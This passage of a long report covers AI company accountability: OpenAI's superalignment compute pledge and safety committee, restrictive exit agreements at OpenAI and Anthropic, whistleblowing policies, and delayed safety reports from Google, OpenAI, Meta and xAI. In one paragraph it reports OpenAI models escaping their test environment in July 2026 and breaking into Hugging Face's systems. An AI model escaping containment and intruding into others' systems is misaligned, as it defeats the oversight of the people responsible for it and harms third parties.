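
The timing of the explanation is also weak evidence against OpenAI. If the pledge had always been company-wide, the obvious time to say so was in May, when Kahn asked, but companies often ignore reporters for other reasons.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave more detail in an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the article, in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

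A share of 1% or 2% does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its commitment, because it is a share of the company's total compute, while the commitment was based on the amount OpenAI had in July 2023. If the total had since tripled, 2% of it would equal 6% of the July 2023 amount, slightly more than the 5% a year that an even spread requires. On the most lenient reading, the team might therefore have been on schedule. Murati's reported remark that the commitment was unrealistic is harder to reconcile with that reading, because an executive who thought the company was on schedule would have had no reason to say so.

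OpenAI could settle most of this with records it presumably has. Its budgets and internal messages from the summer of 2023 would show whether managers assigned the 20% to the team, to the problem or to safety in general. To judge whether OpenAI has kept the pledge, an auditor would also need usage figures that outsiders lack and a list of the projects OpenAI counts toward it. OpenAI gave neither in its 2024 answers. The four years end in July 2027, so under the pledge's literal wording OpenAI still has time to provide the compute, although after ten months it dissolved the team it had called its chief bet.

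### The committee and the safety teams after 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI closed another group, the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, left the same year. According to NeuronFeed, she later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined and had become more of a product company over time.

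Kolter gave a different picture when he testified in the same case in May 2026. He said about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, including an alignment team and a preparedness team, and some of the two closed groups' research continued elsewhere in the company (Lopatto and Field, 2026). This is compatible with what Campbell said, because a company can employ many people on the safety of its products and still do less of the long-range research that Leike wanted.

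Kolter also testified that the committee had used its authority, formally requesting the delay of a model twice and causing other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. OpenAI has not said which two models these were, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The public learned of the delays about a year and eight months after the committee gained its authority, and only because Musk had sued.

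By then the committee rested on more than OpenAI's word. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed this, and they obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, has gone through them one by one. Several concern the committee:

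- it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, now the OpenAI Foundation;
- it can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release;
- its chair may not sit on the company's own board, though he may observe its meetings;
- within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

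These conditions make the committee much harder to abolish quietly than it was in 2024, but nobody can easily tell how well it works. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight of the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines what the committee may approve or block.

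The gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee's power to delay a release would not have stopped the attack, because the models were still being tested. It would have needed to intervene in how OpenAI ran its tests, which its contractual rights may or may not allow. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

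Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, joined the committee on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a director of the nonprofit only and attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. This appears to make him the second nonprofit-only director whom the attorneys general required by late October.

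Christiano has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, but he will not take part in its model evaluations or in any of its work involving OpenAI.

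## Contracts that barred former staff from criticism: OpenAI and Anthropic

Leike explained on X why he had resigned, but most people who left OpenAI around that time gave no public reason. On the day of his thread, 17 May 2024, the news site Vox published a likely explanation. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares or share-like units they had already earned.

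### How the exit papers worked

Employees at start-ups often receive much of their pay as equity, and they assume it is theirs once it has vested. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so a long-serving employee could have millions of dollars at stake. Rather than offering departing employees extra money in return for silence, as a company might, OpenAI offered them equity they had already earned.

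*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Employees had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". They could not make disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI’s reputation". Employees who broke these terms were liable for any damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit. Another clause barred them from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. According to the post, this covered almost anything that might hurt the business, but Jacob Hilton, a former employee, thought it only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business contacts with them.

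The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement more effective, because former employees who said nothing about OpenAI appeared to have no complaints and could not warn colleagues still at the company what to expect when they left. The post used a list of former staff to estimate that more than 500 people might have signed since 2017, though several people on the original list turned out never to have signed. Some of the possible signers had gone on to work in AI policy or safety testing, where they might have to judge OpenAI.

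OpenAI also gave people little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

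One employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed the threat, warning him in new documents that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees on terms the company arranges. Someone shut out of every tender offer would still own the equity but might have no way to turn it into money.

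Kokotajlo, one of the safety researchers who had left before Leike, refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he gave up was about 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from discussing some of what he knew.

### Six days of replies

OpenAI first replied on 17 May, after Piper's article appeared. A spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

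The complaint stood even if OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, because the threat of cancellation could by itself keep former staff quiet. Those who stayed quiet because of it would have given OpenAI no reason to carry it out. Kokotajlo had left believing that he was giving up his shares.

Altman posted an apology on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision allowing it and that the provision should never have been there. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that the company had already been fixing the papers for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him. An OpenAI spokesperson told IT Brew that the post was the company's full statement (*Sam Altman ‘genuinely embarrassed’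 by OpenAI’s ultra-restrictive NDAs*).

Altman's post left it to former employees to ask him, one at a time, to release them from the ban on criticism. He also made no promise about share sales.

On 22 May Vox published documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim not to have known. He had signed the papers, dated 10 April 2023, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, departing employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a general release (a waiver of legal claims) within 60 days. The papers also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

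Kwon had told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". But Kwon had signed the separation letter himself, so his account is hard to accept without an explanation of how he had missed the provision.

The evidence about Altman is less direct. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested he knew about the clauses. The documents prove that he approved the terms, but chief executives can sign long legal documents without reading every clause. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the papers without his knowledge and received no direct answer. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known. The declaration is one former colleague's account,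 given in support of a brief against the company, and does not settle whether Altman knew.

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff at a meeting on the day of the second Vox report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening OpenAI announced it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones. A spokesperson added that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". By 23 May it was messaging former staff.

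This reversal came within six days and addressed the point in dispute, so the reporting very probably caused much of it. If OpenAI had begun to fix the exit paperwork a month earlier, as Altman and Kwon claimed, it might have changed the terms for employees who left later anyway. But neither man described any earlier plan to contact the hundreds who had already signed, and as late as 18 May Altman was still asking them to contact him.

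### What the messages voided

In the messages, which CNBC saw, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. Non-solicitation terms typically restrict former staff from recruiting a company's employees or customers.

The release had one stated exception, for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the person leaving. This is why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to a "majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not name those it left out, but the reporter who had broken the story later wrote that they included Sutskever and probably the founders of Anthropic. If so, the exception covered few people, but they included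 some of those who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions.

The wording of the messages varied, former employees reported in comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. OpenAI told some that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement as a whole. It released another, who had worked there in 2017, only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The secrecy clause apparently still forbade him to mention the agreement, so he wrote to the company for permission to talk about it and got it.

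A former employee who now works at METR questioned whether OpenAI's informal email could change the original agreement, which required a document signed by both sides for any change to its terms. The same person had legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable anyway. OpenAI would also find it very awkward to sue someone after publicly promising not to, so the practical risk was probably small.

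Outsiders could not easily check how many people OpenAI had released. Only five had publicly reported being released when the LessWrong post appeared, and its authors suspected that many had never received a message. The Vox reporter disagreed. She had heard from many former employees who had been released, and apart from those with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not been. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get a message but could get a release by asking. Her account is more convincing than a count of public statements, since most people have little reason to announce that they may now criticise a former employer.

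Former staff still had reasons to keep quiet. The METR employee thought the non-disparagement clause had mattered less than ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person learned at the company, and AI companies' informal power over researchers who want to work with them. OpenAI gave up neither, so a former employee who could now call its safety work poor might still be unable to describe the test or meeting that showed it.

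### The rules for selling shares

OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity also left open whether it would let former staff sell their equity. In late May, a former employee asked the company in writing whether it would exclude people from tender offers under any circumstances. He had not received a reply when CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) appeared on 11 June. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had offered all eligible former employees the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed.

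Former staff usually sold months after current staff, could sell less, and had to comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI". The company could also buy back their units at any time for "fair market value". The buyback term alarmed people who had reported to the tax authorities, each time they received units, that the fair market value was $0. OpenAI replied that it had never required anyone to sell at that price.

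Within about two weeks it had changed most of these rules, in an internal document that CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes:

| | Earlier rules | Rules from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on sales | In at least two sales, $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff | The same limit for both |
| Former staff at competitors | Separate transactions outside the official tender offer | The same treatment as other former staff |
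| Forced sale at "fair market value" | At OpenAI's sole discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it |

OpenAI kept one preference for current employees, who would have priority if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy.

In the next sale, in December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from about 400 current and former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*). Each could sell up to $10 million. If too many wanted to sell, OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each, the old limit. But the eligible shares were worth $2 billion in all, so even if everyone had sold as much as possible, only a fifth would have gone unsold. The rules appeared to let even Anthropic's leaders take part if they still held OpenAI shares.

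Former employees were still included in a much larger sale that Clark (2025) reported in August 2025 in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. The change had therefore lasted more than a year, at least for their right to take part.

OpenAI was less willing to make the promise to legislators. In their July 2024 letter, the five senators asked it to commit to removing any other terms that could punish employees for raising concerns in public, such as exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI answered only that it had never cancelled vested equity, would not do so, and had updated its documents. Since it had already told staff that former employees could sell on nearly equal terms, agreeing would have required little more of it. Without that commitment, a former employee could still wonder whether sharp public criticism might count as a breach of company policy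 at the next sale.

### Demands from employees, a regulator and a senator

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), asking for more than OpenAI had granted. Eleven of them came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests that the events of May had not convinced them they could speak safely. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

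The signatories addressed all advanced AI companies and asked them to commit to four principles:

1. to make and enforce no agreement against criticism about risks, and not to retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit";
2. to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism;
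4. not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The word "hindering" in the first principle covers excluding people from share sales as well as cancelling their equity. OpenAI had largely met that principle's terms on agreements by the time the letter appeared. The fourth principle would have burdened the companies most, because it would let an employee decide when internal channels had failed and then publish secrets. A company has fair reasons to resist that, since the documents may contain commercial plans or details that would help someone misuse a model. The signatories argued that employees should keep this freedom only while no adequate anonymous process exists, so a company could avoid the problem by setting one up.

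An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline for employees and its new Safety and Security Committee. The company or its board ran both, but the letter had also asked for an outside body.

Whistleblowers from OpenAI then complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company had used "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements. They also wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July, and The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. US securities rules forbid companies from impeding people from reporting possible violations to the SEC, and an agreement's wording can break those rules even if the company never enforces it. OpenAI's argument that it had never acted on its threats would therefore have been a weak defence against this complaint.

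Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower protection, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) wrote that his staff had spoken with OpenAI's staff twice in July and requested records. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements and, if so, whether he could have copies. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He requested answers by 15 August.

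Unlike OpenAI's apologies, copies of the new contracts would have shown whether the terms had changed. The second question addressed the main complaint, because employees are unlikely to speak to a regulator if they must ask their employer first. Grassley also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May 2024. According to the report, the episode had led several current and former employees to speak out. The old exit agreements could have kept such an episode from the public. In May 2025 Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

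### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In early July 2024, after LessWrong users raised the matter, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the site that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

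The two companies' practices differed in what departing employees stood to lose. Someone who turned down Anthropic's terms lost severance pay, which they had not yet earned, but kept their existing shares. The effect on the public was more similar, since in both cases a former employee might have had a contractual reason for silence that nobody else knew about. McCandlish expressed regret that it had been unclear whether people could mention some of the agreements.

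By his account, Anthropic began its review two weeks after the first Vox report and about a month before he answered the criticism on LessWrong. The scandal at OpenAI is the most likely reason for the review. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. This is a firmer commitment than a forum comment, but it protects only criticism about safety. OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard papers altogether.

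### Who has published a whistleblowing policy

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy sets out how employees can report problems internally, including anonymously, and confirms their right to go to government agencies. It addresses part of the complaint to the SEC and partly meets the second principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It does not give staff an independent outside organisation to report to, which the signatories had asked for.

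Publishing the policy lets employees show it to a lawyer before they report anything, without revealing that they work at the company or are thinking of complaining. It also lets outsiders look for gaps. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, campaigned in 2025 for all the leading developers to publish their policies.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted in its safety index that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic had not. It added that OpenAI had done so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. Anthropic had described some of its protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

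OpenAI had expanded its whistleblowing policy by January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious risks. The law is at least as likely as the 2024 criticism to have prompted the expansion. But it does not require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and it is unclear how many of the other four had published theirs in full by late 2026.

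## Late and missing safety reports: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and three comparisons

When a company publishes its safety test results, outsiders can judge a model without waiting for an employee to speak up. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing these results. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and within days anyone could use it for free. Google published its safety results in parts over the next three months, and in August a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promises.

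| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card |
| 2 April | A Google DeepMind spokesperson tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that there is still no card |
| 16 April | Google publishes a first card, without results on dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | Google adds those results |
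| June | Google makes the model generally available and publishes a longer technical report |
| 30 June | The campaign group PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | PauseAI's British branch publishes the parliamentarians' letter |

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, was among the first to object. It noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, it might be able to help too, and Google had published no test results showing whether it could.

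### What the first card left out

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the model's release. Most of its seven pages describe the model, its hardware and its benchmark scores. The safety section lists the kinds of tests Google ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities under its safety framework. But it gives figures only for automated tests of everyday matters, such as how often the model broke Google's content rules and how politely it refused requests.

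Even these figures are hard to interpret, because Google reported them only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In text conversations, for example, the new model broke the rules 3.6 percentage points less often. The card does not give either model's rate, so a reader can't tell whether Google had removed most of the problem or a small part of it. The main safety limitations it lists are that Gemini refused some harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

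Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the documentation "meager". He said it lacked red-teaming results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for a biological weapon. He thought Google had either not finished its tests before the release or decided to hold back the results until every Google user had the model.

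On 28 April Google added what TIME describes as a 17-page document with results on dangerous capabilities. Under its framework, Google defines a "critical capability level" for each severe risk, the point at which a model could contribute to serious harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below that level as an early warning.

The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* reports that the model had reached no critical level but had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google also found that the model gave detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but could not consistently get a user through the hardest steps.

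The public had therefore been using the model for 34 days before Google disclosed that the model's cyber result had triggered an internal alert. Google's own assessment was that this put nobody in serious danger. But outsiders had more reason to want the cyber result in March than any other, and the first model card omitted it.

It is also unclear when Google ran these tests. On 2 April its spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Staff outside the development team run assurance evaluations, mainly to test whether a model follows content policies, so the statement did not clearly cover dangerous capabilities. The April card did list dangerous-capability tests among those held "prior to release". Google removed that phrase from the May version and wrote instead that its tests of the previous generation,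 Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

Google's framework allows it to rely on tests of an earlier model. The company sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it assumes no model built before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on tests of its predecessor without breaking its own rules, and Bankston's first suspicion would still have been partly right. The change in wording may also have been ordinary editing.

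Critics may have put too much weight on the release date. A company uses its strongest models internally before it sells them, and a dangerous model could do harm then, so testing in time matters more than when the public reads the results. But without other information, a missing model card was the best clue outsiders had to whether Google had finished testing.

The May version also shows that the first card's numbers meant little on their own. Google had revised its tests and recalculated the results for the same March model. The improvement in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3, while the drop in rule-breaking text answers increased from 3.6 points to 7. Google warned that the new figures were not comparable with the old ones.

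### How Google defended itself

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the first detailed defence on 3 April. She told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an "experimental" release, which Google put out in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into production.

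The release was fairly wide. TIME notes that days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people’s hands asap".

The White House commitments also contain no exception for releases labeled experimental. Gemini 2.5 Pro was public, and Google said it was ahead of its rivals.

Google had apparently made this distinction before, though. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no card for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released that model only as an experimental one. Under this practice, a model that never leaves the experimental stage never gets a card, however many people have used it.

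By mid-April Google was calling the model a "preview" and now defended itself by pointing to the longer report still to come. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a full safety report "once per model family", after making the final version generally available. As promised, the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), appeared in June, about three months after the first release.

The White House and Seoul texts don't forbid such a wait, because neither sets a deadline. The code of conduct that Google accepted after a G7 meeting in October 2023, which Nolan and Kahn also cite, calls for public reports on systems' capabilities and limitations but sets no deadline either. Bankston raised a different concern, that under Google's "once per model family" rule a specialized version of a model might never get safety results of its own. Companies often train a finished model further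 for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version can behave quite differently from the original.

The spokesperson also told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". This is defensible as a claim about timing, but weaker as a claim about what Google had published by 17 April, when Fortune reported the statement. The first card had no results on dangerous capabilities or red-teaming and did not discuss fairness or bias, all of which companies are asked to cover under the White House text. The exception for results that would be irresponsible to publish can hardly have applied, since Google published its dangerous-capability results within two weeks.

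The criticism probably led Google to publish the first model card earlier than planned. Doshi had promised one for the production launch, and Google published it two months before general availability. But Google might have counted the April preview as the start of production, in which case the card came roughly on schedule.

### Who outside Google tested the model

Google did worst on its Seoul promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks. In April, Fortune asked whether Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, or to its US counterpart. The UK institute had received earlier generations of Gemini. Google's spokesperson replied but did not answer the question.

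The first card mentions no outside testers. The 28 April update refers to "third party external testers" without naming them or giving their results. This left a gap on chemical weapons in particular. Google wrote that its own experts did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks and that its outside testers covered chemistry, but it reported only its internal results.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of explicitly violating this Seoul commitment. The accusation seems right for the five months after the release. Because the commitment includes the words "if at all", Google could have kept it by stating that no government had tested the model, but it did not tell reporters whether any had.

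Google did not answer until August, when it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March. TIME does not report when the other three received it.

When testers get a model before its release, the company can still quietly fix any problems they find, or hold the model back, before people are using it. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release therefore did not serve the purpose of the Bletchley Park agreement on access before release. The Seoul text does not strictly require earlier access, since it asks companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

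Google's use of "experimental" also affects whether the institute's testing counts as pre-deployment. If deployment means general availability, the institute could have received Gemini 2.5 Pro in April or May and still have tested it before deployment. Receiving it then would have been too late if deployment begins when the public can first use a model.

### The protest and the letter

PauseAI wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, but its campaign against Google asked only that the company keep its existing promises. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the demonstration on 30 June was the group's largest so far. Joseph Miller, director of the British branch, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their commitments too, and that his group focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

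PauseAI volunteers also emailed their representatives and asked them to sign an open letter. At publication it had 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They sit in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and include the former defence secretary Lord Browne. They asked Google DeepMind to:

1. define a model as deployed once the public can use it;
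2. publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
3. state for each release which governments and independent organisations test the model, and when.

The letter is not quite fair to Google. It describes the "minimal" card as the only document published, omitting the April update and the June technical report, although PauseAI's own timeline mentions them. Its complaint about outside testers was still accurate when the letter was signed.

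In reply, Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google also stood by its testing and reporting processes. Neither statement included a new definition of deployment or a timeline. For one model, Google partly met the third demand by naming testers to TIME.

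### GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4

OpenAI also published late. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published the system card 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI did at least give Transformer some information about its safety tests when asked.

OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI published a system card for those two models when it released them the same week.

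This defence fits the White House wording better than any of Google's, since the promise covers only models that advance the frontier. It is less reassuring about safety. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level that would have led it to withhold the model. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a card, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

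In May OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. Readers could compare how often the models produced forbidden content or made things up, and how often attempts to bypass their safeguards succeeded. The hub partly addressed the criticism, and OpenAI could update it between releases. It did not cover dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, so it could not resolve the question Kahn and Nolan had raised.

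Meta released Llama 4 with a model card on 5 April, but Kahn and Nolan found the card about as short and lacking in detail as Google's first one, and safety experts also criticised it. The lack of detail matters more for a model like Llama 4 because Meta cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July with no safety report. On X, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check the fact they complained about. Marks conceded that the other companies' release practices had problems too, and argued that they at least did some testing before release and documented it. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Like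 Google in early April, xAI was asking the public to trust tests whose results it had not shown.

xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It includes results on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Nine days after that date, TIME still wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online later than its date suggests.

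### How quickly reports came after the criticism

From August 2025 the delays mostly disappeared:

| Model | Public release | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | System card | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short model card | 22 days; 34 for dangerous capabilities |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | Short model card | Same day |
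| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Not applicable |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card | 42 days, going by the card's date |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 1 August 2025 | Model card | Same day |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | System card | Same day |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | Model card | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Model card | Same day |
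| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 system card | Same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | Model card | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026, restricted access | Model card | At most 13 days |

Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives the date Google last updated each one. When that is also the model's release date, as for Gemini 3 Pro, the card came out no later than the model. Google last updated the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October 2026, but may have published a first version on the day it announced the model.

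The table supports a firmer conclusion about Google than about the other developers. Its entries for OpenAI and xAI end in 2025, and it has no Meta model after Llama 4. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5 on the day of release, but this was less of a change because OpenAI had also published the card for o3 and o4-mini on time in April.

Google's practice had begun to change before the parliamentarians wrote. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company as saying it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and would first give the model to trusted testers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day subscribers got access.

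The extra time was useful. Deep Think reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. This account comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on dangerous capabilities. Google published it in the same month it released Gemini 3 Pro, so at most 12 days after the model.

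Gemini 3 Pro is the best test of whether Google had changed, because Google offered it to developers as a preview. Under the rule it had defended in April, Google could have waited for general availability to publish a full safety report. Instead, it published the model card on release day and the dangerous-capability report within the month. It also wrote that it assesses risks for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which is close to the definition the parliamentarians had wanted.

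The reports have also become more useful to outsiders, who can now see how quickly the models' cybersecurity ability grew by comparing Google's published results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main cybersecurity test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, apparently the same set, but none of the 13 in a newer, harder set.

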